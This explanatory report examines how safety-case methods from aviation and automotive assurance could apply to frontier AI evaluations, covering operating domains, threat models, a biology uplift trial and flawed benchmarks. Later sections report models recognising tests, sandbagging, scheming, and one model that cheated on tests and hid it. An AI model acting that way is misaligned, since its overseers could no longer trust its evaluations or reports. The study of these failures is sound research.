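Aviation regulators did not anticipate neural networks when they wrote the existing rules. For a new kind of feature, EASA can issue an extra requirement called a special condition, and it has issued one on the trustworthiness of AI. The American regulator, the FAA, has worked more case by case and sets out its position on each application in an issue paper.

Daedalean, which makes camera-based aids for pilots, had worked with EASA on two reports about adapting design assurance to machine learning. In December 2021 it applied for approval of a system that detects other aircraft. By April 2022 the FAA had issued an issue paper and EASA a Certification Review Item, and the company planned to have its certificate in 2023. In an interview with Vertical, a helicopter magazine, a Daedalean representative still hoped to certify the "very first ML-enabled avionics"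 by the end of the year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also wrote that the first approvals might come within the following 12 months, beginning with systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun. None of these accounts reports a completed approval, and it is unclear whether EASA had granted one by October 2026.

### Does following the process prevent accidents?

SMIRK shows that a competent team can follow AMLAS from beginning to end, but this evidence does not show whether doing so prevents accidents. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and the MLEAP consortium studied ways of checking data and models without measuring any effect on accident rates. Measuring that effect would require comparing systems built under the requirements with similar systems built without them.

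The usual objection to process-based assurance is that a team can complete every step and still build something unsafe. Writing documents takes time that engineers could spend looking for faults, and an assessor who receives a full set may be too easily satisfied. SMIRK gives this objection some support. Its team formally inspected the requirements, brought in independent testers and had the safety case peer reviewed, yet a limit of 1 per cent became 3 per cent between the requirement and the test. Borg and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that there is no settled way to decide when a safety case covers a concern well enough.

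A defender of AMLAS can answer that outsiders can see the changed limit only because AMLAS required the team to record both the requirement and the result. A single accuracy score would not have revealed it. AMLAS also requires tests of the finished component, so a team cannot comply through records of good practice alone. When the failures that matter are very rare, no practical amount of testing can measure their rate, so regulators must base some of their confidence on how engineers built the system.

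Paterson and colleagues also argue from history. When software spread quickly into safety-related systems, engineers settled on safety cases as the best approach, and rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control now require them. This is good evidence that regulators find safety cases useful, but weaker evidence that the cases reduce accidents, because these industries also have backup systems, trained operators and investigations after serious failures, and the effects of each are hard to separate.

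A small experiment could test part of the claim without waiting for accident statistics. Researchers could plant known faults in a data set, such as wrong labels or a missing type of clothing, and ask some teams to check it against the data requirements and others to check it however they liked. Something like half of this experiment happened by accident in SMIRK. The rule that verification data must be new to the model led to the safety cage being tested on the construction worker, which exposed a fault that the internal tests had missed. The fault was reported in the results tables, but the safety case still passed.

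## What can the requirements refer to when a model has no fixed task or operating domain?

Borg and colleagues specified the road, lighting and pedestrians SMIRK was designed for, so its verification data could be checked against that description. A dataset with no children, or with no pedestrians 70 metres away, would have failed a stated requirement. The developer of a frontier model has no comparable description against which to check an evaluation suite, because users can ask the model to correct a poem, plan a diet or search a company's network for weaknesses, whether or not the developer foresaw the request.

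The main objection to transferring the requirements is that a frontier model has no fixed task or operating domain for them to refer to. Hawkins and colleagues write that, under AMLAS, safety considerations are "only meaningful once scoped within the wider system and operational context". The top claim in the safety case therefore comes with a description of the system, its environment and the machine-learning component's role. One of their examples is a model that predicts which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. Its predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which depend on demand and capacity. The same patient records could therefore be relevant data for one hospital and poor data for another, and nobody could tell which from the records alone.

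Engineers judge whether data is complete and representative against a description of the system's operating domain. A frontier model has no bounded operating domain to describe and no required function, and nobody selected its training data to encode safety requirements.

### No agreed list of what varies

Engineers can test a pedestrian detector despite its huge number of possible inputs, because they have reduced them to a short list of things that vary and matter, such as distance, light and pose. Even a small greyscale picture, with 100 pixels on each side and 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10<sup>24000</sup> possible versions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, which is far fewer, so the number of inputs is not the main difficulty in testing it.

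*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products (2023)* proposes dimensions that engineers can use to specify the parameters of an aviation system's operational design domain (ODD). It also categorizes the data that the system may meet in operation and identifies how each category affects the system as a whole. There is no agreed list of parameters for requests in ordinary language. Length and language are easy to record, but they don't distinguish a request to patch a flaw in a server from a request to exploit it, which may differ by a single word.

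Developers that run their own services could use their logs to estimate the mix of subjects and languages in last month's ordinary use, then build a suite that represents it. That suite would be a reasonable basis for claims about everyday errors but a poor one for claims about severe harms, because the requests that could lead to severe harm may be a handful among millions, and an old model's logs don't show what people will try when a new one can do more.

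Aviation engineers know which aircraft system they are describing, but they also have difficulty defining its operating domain, so the difference from frontier AI is partly one of degree. EASA wants developers to define an ODD for each learned component, but Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, points out that it gives them no format or method for doing so. Werner proposes a table-based language that builds on ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard for specifying ODDs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* still calls it a "key remaining challenge" to define the domain at each level, from the whole system down to the neural network, and to keep the levels traceable to one another.

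### Tests that have to show failure

Engineers use a system's required function to determine which outputs are correct. In a conference paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities begin by asking an applicant what task the system supports, where its domain ends, and what people should not use it for. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to answer the first two questions.

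*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that defining a model's function as acting in line with human values gives a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm could follow if the system did exactly that. For example, getting a passenger to the airport on time is a system requirement for a car, but the requirement to stop for people on the crossing comes from analysing how the trip could hurt someone. A developer who has trained a model to behave well therefore still needs a hazard analysis.

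For severe harms, developers do have particular tasks in mind, which the model must not be able to perform. The pedestrian detector's engineers claim that it finds at least 93 per cent of people within a stated domain, and a suitable sample of pictures can support that directly. In an inability argument, developers claim that no attempt within a realistic attacker's means would succeed, but a test suite contains only some of those attempts. One clear success can refute the claim, while a hundred failures support it only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

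Suppose a model has a 1 in 50 chance of completing a certain break-in on each independent attempt. A tester who runs the task 10 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one. The attacker needs only the model's best result, whereas a pedestrian's safety depends on how the detector performs as they cross.

The reversal also changes which test data are cautious. The difficult conditions that AMLAS calls for in verification data are cautious for a detector because they make the test harder to pass, but hard tasks make an inability suite easier to pass. A model may fail 100 tasks that most specialists also fail and still be able to do everything a competent criminal needs. A cautious suite would contain the easiest tasks that someone must complete to cause the harm. If a well-equipped model fails those after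 many attempts, the developer has some reason to think that it cannot complete the whole sequence. The tasks must be necessary, though, because a model may fail at something people find simple and do well at something they find hard.

### Training data that nobody chose for safety

AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, requires a safety case to include arguments about the data and about how the team created and tested the model during development, as well as one about verification, so the case does not depend on test results alone. If a pedestrian detector does well on 1,000 night pictures, the assessor can also read that its training set included many unlit streets and why the engineers chose this network over others, so the test result confirms what the assessor already had reason to expect.

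Developers gather most of a frontier model's early training data for quantity and breadth, so they include few documents specifically to teach the model a stated safety requirement. When the model scores badly on a dangerous task, the assessor has no records linking training data to safety requirements that could explain why. The model may lack the knowledge, or the testers' prompts may have failed to elicit it. Khlaaf observes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. EASA says the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

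A developer who adopts only the test requirements therefore has a weaker safety case than a car engineer with an equally good test. Suppose a safe component is ten times as likely as an unsafe one to produce a good result. An assessor who starts with a 50 per cent probability of safety, based on the training records, should raise it to about 91 per cent after a good result. An assessor without such records, who starts at 20 per cent, should raise it only to about 71 per cent.

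Developers can replace some of the missing support. In later stages of training, they choose examples to teach particular behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, and they could document those examples much as AMLAS requires. They could also remove documents on dangerous subjects from the early data and log what they removed. That would help an inability argument, although a model might piece the knowledge together from related material or find it with a search tool. The 2021 AMLAS guidance allows for this kind of partial use, stating that types of machine learning outside its main focus may also benefit from it, particularly from its treatment of safety requirements and data management.

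### One domain for each use

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that evaluating the safety of general-purpose models is intractable without a defined operating envelope, because they have so many applications and each brings its own risks. Khlaaf proposes defining one by borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving, and carrying out a separate risk assessment for every intended use. Aviation authorities already do something similar when they approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore rejects the idea that anyone must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

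The proposed ODD has five categories:

- The application, such as law, journalism or human health. Khlaaf lists 17 examples.
- The people involved, including end users, data labellers, the people whose data the model uses, and anyone who is supposed to check its output.
- The "vector", or the part of the system through which a harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
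- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language.
- The organisation's assets, such as data, computing equipment and money.

The assessor goes through every category, even those that don't look risky, and lists the hazards that could arise in the chosen use. Each hazard then gets an index, its probability multiplied by its severity. The results help the developer decide which hazards need a safeguard.

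A domain of this kind is useful for data requirements only if a data set could fail to match it. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to draft discharge letters for adult patients only, using ward notes, and a doctor reads every draft. A test set would be incomplete if it had no patients who take more than ten medicines, or if it had notes only from surgical wards when the hospital meant to use the model on every ward. If a third of the hospital's patients are over 80, about a third of the patients in a representative test set should be too. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also applies the ODD beyond driving, to high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The approach suits them because the Act classes most such systems by their intended use.

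The five categories would not be enough alone. "Human health" covers both hospital letters and advice about a sprained ankle, which is so broad that nobody could show that a data set for it was incomplete. Someone has to specify the wards, medicines and patient ages for one deployment, then do similar work for the next.

The bigger difficulty is that Khlaaf's ODD describes intended use. The hospital can enforce its domain by accepting only ward notes from logged-in staff. A developer who offers a general assistant to the public can't restrict its use in this way, and no intended use includes helping someone plan a cyber-attack. Khlaaf's proposal therefore works well for the hospital but not for a public chat service. A supporter could reply that this is the correct result, because a company that can't say where its product is supposed to operate shouldn't call it safe. That would be consistent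 with aviation practice, but it would also rule out a safety case for general release unless the developer found another boundary for the claim.

### Threat models as domains

A threat model describes who could use a model to cause harm, what steps they would take, and how the model would help. It could set the scope of claims about severe misuse. The developer would not have to show that the model is safe for uses such as writing poems or planning diets, because the claims would cover only a few catastrophes and the conditions that could lead to them.

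Suppose a threat model describes an attack on a water company by two people with ordinary programming skills, three months and a few thousand pounds. They must find a computer they can reach from the internet, get into it, move from the office network to the control network, and send working commands to the pumps. They can give the AI model a command line and try as often as they like.

A suite of 200 tasks that only test getting into the first computer would be incomplete, because it leaves three of the four steps untested. A suite that allows the model one attempt and no command line would fail on relevance, because the attackers would have more attempts and a command line. A threat model can rule out data sets in this way only if it is this detailed. One as vague as "novices might use the model for cyber-attacks" would rule out almost none.

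Representativeness is harder to carry over because attackers can choose the routes where a model helps them most, whereas fog occurs regardless of how well a pedestrian detector works in it. If a model gives useful help on only one of ten routes to the same damage, it helps 10 per cent of the time on average across the routes, but attackers who find that route get help whenever they use it. The developer should therefore report the model's performance on each route and pay most attention to the highest score.

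The list of routes is also difficult to check. Engineers can film a road for a year and count the foggy days, but severe attacks are rare and the people planning them hide what they are doing. Specialists can review the list and add to it after an incident, but a suite can still cover every route in its threat model and miss one that the threat model omits. The team behind the prostate-cancer tool missed a hazard until the tool was in clinical use, but a developer can't responsibly wait for a mass-casualty attack to reveal a missing route.

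Khlaaf has doubts about borrowing threat modelling from computer security, because security engineers use it to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety engineers want to protect the surroundings from the system. But frontier developers use the term for analysing the harm that people could do with a model, so their threat models are closer to hazard analyses. Khlaaf allows for this by treating a threat as a type of hazard that a wider safety assessment can include. Khlaaf also cites several works that found security scoring schemes subjective, a criticism that applies more directly to frontier developers. A developer who ranked routes to harm by such scores could leave one out because a few experts thought it unlikely.

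Khlaaf thinks developers also misuse the borrowed term "red-teaming". In computer security, red-teaming tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. Developers who probe a model for harmful outputs are doing something closer to stress testing, in which engineers try inputs at the edge of what a component should handle. A detailed threat model would help developers decide where that edge is.

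### Assuring the system around the model

People use a frontier model through some larger system, such as a chat service, a coding tool or the hospital's letter-writing program. The University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, published in 2025, addresses the safety of that whole system in its context, and evidence about the model is one part of the safety case. York presents it as covering both narrow AI components and general-purpose systems built on frontier models.

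Even if the model has no required function, the safeguards around it do. A filter, for example, might have to catch 99 per cent of requests for help with cyber-attacks. A high score is then a good result, as with the pedestrian detector, and the filter's test data can be inadequate in familiar ways. The harmful requests might all be in English, or they might all state their purpose openly. The data requirements therefore become easier to apply once a model has a dangerous ability and the developer has to rely on safeguards.

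Safeguards can also reduce how much the developer has to show about the model itself. Hawkins and colleagues allow less assurance for an ML component when a non-ML component backs it up. They also tell engineers to consider human oversight and people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Similarly, EASA may not require formal qualification for an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for a safety-related task without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. In the hospital, the doctor provides such a check only by comparing each letter with the notes, and a busy doctor may not do that every time.

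Whole-system assurance still needs a context. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues give this as access for anyone with a free online account. These users can't retrain the model or inspect its parameters, so tests that rely on doing so would not be relevant. But the context doesn't limit users' skills, purposes or languages, and few data sets could fail a requirement to match it. To test the filter, the developer also has to describe the requests that attackers might send, which again requires a threat model.

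If a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, anyone can run the model outside the original system, without its filter or account checks. The original developer cannot describe in advance the new systems that people will build with the model.

### EASA's position on language models

EASA's plans for its September 2026 conference in Cologne listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report on the conference, describes EASA as moving towards domain-specific requirements. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, says they are within the paper's scope.

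According to the post, Proposed Issue 03 covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The post adds that companies could use off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality (how much damage a failure could cause) and with careful evaluation of the models' performance.

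These positions are compatible if EASA assesses a particular application rather than everything the model can do. Suppose an airline uses a language model to summarise maintenance logs for two types of aircraft. Its engineers can specify the aircraft types, the language, the length of the logs and the abbreviations that mechanics use. A test set without those abbreviations would not meet the requirements. This approach combines Khlaaf's domain for each use with York's attention to the surrounding system, and adds a limit on how much can depend on the model.

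*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also reports that EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a particular rule can at least show that it arose under conditions the applicant had declared the system could handle. This doesn't show that the output is right, and it requires a declared domain. The post describes the aim as "bounded and managed uncertainty", since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system.

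EASA's approach helps little with the severe harms that frontier developers test for. It would admit off-the-shelf language models where a failure could do limited damage, whereas the sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns events that kill at least 1,000 people. According to the post, EASA could lower the required assurance by one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. These terms come from a draft and may still change. EASA also bases its assurance levels on what happens when a system fails at its job, but an attacker can do harm with a language model that is working correctly.

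## Do the test items measure the behaviour the safety claim is about, and are they scored correctly?

A threat model describes real attackers, but evaluators can rarely test with them. Instead, they give a model virology exam questions, run it on a practice network, or ask volunteers to produce a harmless virus with its help. The results support a safety claim only if these tests are close enough to the harm in the threat model and the scores correctly record what happened. AMLAS covers the first condition under relevance and the correctness of labels under accuracy.

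### Relevance and the gaps a team must justify

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate relevance with an object detector for a vehicle, where every image must show the view from a sensor position representative of the vehicle's own. For a model that diagnoses illness from X-rays in UK hospitals, the images must be representative of those from the types of machine that UK hospitals use. Other machines may process images differently and leave artefacts that would never appear in service.

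In the road-sign example, the team could use German images because AMLAS accepts a proxy if the team justifies the gap in writing. A team that builds a British prognosis system from American hospital data must explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how those differences affect the data's validity. If people without medical training collect scans outside a hospital, the team must argue that neither the setting nor their inexperience affects the images. If the team uses a simulator, it must identify where the simulation differs from the real world and show that those differences do not matter for building a safe system.

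For a frontier suite, the rule could read: "The tasks, tools, number of attempts and users must match those in the threat model, or the developer must state each difference and show that it does not make the model look safer than it is." Suppose evaluators test the attack on the water company using a practice network with up-to-date software and staff who watch for alerts all night, while real water companies of that size have neither. The model would fail more often in the test than in a real attack, so the developer would have to change the network or narrow the claim. A practice network with unusually weak defences would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead the developer to pay for safeguards it didn't need but wouldn't put the public at risk.

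### Biology questions and laboratory work

Developers often use question sets to test for biological risk, and frontier models outperform experts on some of them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models help beginners do physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

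Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. These conditions are closer than those of an exam to what a threat model about novices would describe.

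The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial can't support a developer's claim that the models gave no help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

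Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the low completion rates, they estimate that the models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

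Models that beat experts on paper helped beginners so little partly because experts wrote the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical terms that a beginner wouldn't know to use. Beginners also can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, and in the DNA task the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the right materials at similar rates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

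The question tests are therefore a poor measure of how much help a novice gets, but they err on the cautious side by overstating it. If a model can't answer questions about a procedure, it probably can't guide a beginner through it, so a low score would be useful evidence for an inability argument. Frontier models now score high, and a high score doesn't show whether a model can guide a beginner, so a developer who still wants to argue that these models give novices little help needs evidence like the laboratory trial.

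The trial is also a proxy, and its gaps are more worrying. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. They used mid-2025 models without specialised biology tools. A more practised user with a newer model might get much more help, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Under the restated rule, a developer who cites this trial for a 2026 model would need evidence from outside the trial that the new model helps novices no more than the old ones did.

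### What a benchmark claims to measure

A test has construct validity to the degree that its score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the term when measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or intelligence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts answer the same questions about each one.

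About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 per cent relied entirely on artificial ones. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. By AMLAS's standard, most of these teams used a proxy without examining how it differed from what it was meant to represent.

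Some benchmarks also measure abilities they aren't meant to test. One in five requires answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult to produce. A model that works out how to break into a server but puts its answer in the wrong kind of brackets may get no credit. This matters more in a dangerous-capability test than in a model ranking, because the lost credit makes the model look safer than it is. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

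Repeating such a test wouldn't reveal the fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure. A developer who reports only that a result was reproducible has shown that the test is reliable, which is necessary, but not that the test is relevant.

The review covers research papers from 2018 to 2024, so its percentages may not hold for the suites that developers build to test for biological or cyber risks. Its judgements are also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers who test for severe misuse have one advantage over the academics, because the outcome they worry about is concrete, such as whether the commands reach the pumps. "Harmlessness", which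 Bean and colleagues give as an example of a contested subject, has no such physical outcome, so it is much harder to say what a relevant test of it would contain.

### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector processes the same pixels in the same way whether or not they are part of a test, so an inspector can judge the relevance of a picture by comparing it with the road. The detector may still do worse on simulated pictures than on real ones. A language model, however, can detect signs that a conversation is a test, such as an implausibly convenient set of files, and respond differently. A test item can therefore match the threat model in everything the evaluators thought to specify and still produce behaviour that wouldn't occur in real use.

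Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better than it otherwise would because it is being tested, or worse because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Early measurements relied on what models wrote while reasoning. Li and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming in 2025, the model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research later found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore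 have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

How often models mention a test varies widely. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 per cent of transcripts in one evaluation, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own test environments. The second paper treats its rate as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

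Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models directly. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions after each, such as whether the exchange was part of a real workflow or an assessment. They summarise the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

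These scores show that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues had to use public transcripts as a stand-in for real traffic, and they couldn't check whether the models answered honestly.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed such reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. However, *A Model Organism* also reports that Knecht and colleagues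 (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. The effect seems to be real in some models and tests and negligible in others, so a developer can't assume either result for a new model.

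Even a moderate effect could badly distort a test of how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 5 per cent of real cases, but it recognises 80 per cent of test items as tests and never takes the action in those. The test would show a rate of 1 per cent, and adding more items of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5 per cent.

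Relevance now depends on the model as well as the item. The same suite may give realistic results for one model but not for its successor, so someone has to check it again for each new model. Li and colleagues built a pipeline that makes part of this check practical for outsiders, because it needs only ordinary access to a model. They recommend reporting how recognisable a suite is alongside its results. But when a model scores 0.89, the developer still has to show that the gap is not material, as AMLAS requires for a simulator.

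One way to show this is to interfere with the model's recognition of the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. If a similar adjustment didn't change a new model's behaviour, the developer would have some evidence that recognition wasn't affecting the result. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a model acts as its developers intend (an alignment assessment) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

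The relevance requirement meets the four conditions for meaningful application when the claim is about a dangerous ability and the threat model is detailed. The developer can state the requirement in terms of tasks, tools, attempts and users, and an outsider who sees the threat model can check it. A suite that gives the model too few attempts would fail. Meeting the requirement removes one known cause of misleadingly low scores, although sandbagging could still produce them. The original requirement is not enough for claims about what a model will choose to do when nobody is testing it, because it covers only the contents of the data. A version that also covers whether the model recognises the test can be stated and partly checked, but a suite that meets it adds little confidence until someone can show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

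### From labels to scoring programs

AMLAS also requires teams to specify how accurate their data must be. Suppose a detector has to place every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. A pedestrian fills many pixels, and part of the body may be hidden, so the labellers need to know which point counts as the position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording the part of the body closest to the roadway. That choice makes sense because the car is likely to reach that part first.

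Labels can be wrong even when specialists supply them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by adjudication, settling each disagreement individually. With the adjudicated labels, the same model's errors fell by 30 per cent. To show that labels are accurate, AMLAS suggests having at least three people agree on each one, asking an expert to examine a random sample, or using several data sources so that one faulty instrument doesn't affect all the data. For Ashmore and colleagues, accuracy also covers the software that collects and prepares the data.

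In a frontier suite, an answer key or a scoring program serves as the label. The restated rule would require each task to be possible as described, and its scoring to accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one. Errors again matter most when they make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can complete 90 per cent of the tasks in a cyber suite, but the scoring program wrongly rejects a fifth of its correct solutions. The reported score would be 72 per cent. If the developer's capability threshold were 80 per cent, the faulty scoring would keep the model below it.

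### Broken tasks in coding and mathematics

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. This review was at least as thorough as AMLAS's example of three people agreeing on a label.

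*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair with a different function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the description of one mathematical bug covered a single fault, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.

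The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4 per cent is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. They found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which leaves about 95 unsolved. If the leading model failed most of the flawed problems, they could account for most of its failures. But OpenAI found signs that models had passed flawed problems because they had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

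OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed.

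Some SWE-bench Pro tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1 per cent. The scores also suggest that models were passing broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3 per cent, but if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still need to pass about 75 broken ones to reach that score.

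The errors therefore both raise and lower the score, so adding a few points cannot correct for them. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, and it uses capability measurements in decisions under its safety framework.

Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, although they might seem easier to score than code because a problem can have a single correct answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By 12 June, after further review, Epoch AI was reporting on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page that an update had addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. The corrected set has 338 problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors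 in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary of Epoch's announcement, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same.

If that summary is right, a researcher who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics lost little by using the faulty version. But a safety team compares each score with a fixed threshold, and an error that lowers every model's score by ten points could put all of them below the threshold when they should be above it.

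### How to score a model that cheats

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test setup, obtained answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other publicly tested model METR had evaluated.

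The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts. Its standard method marks them as failures and gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR (2026) counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards at 24 hours, the model would fall below the threshold under the standard method and above it under the other two.

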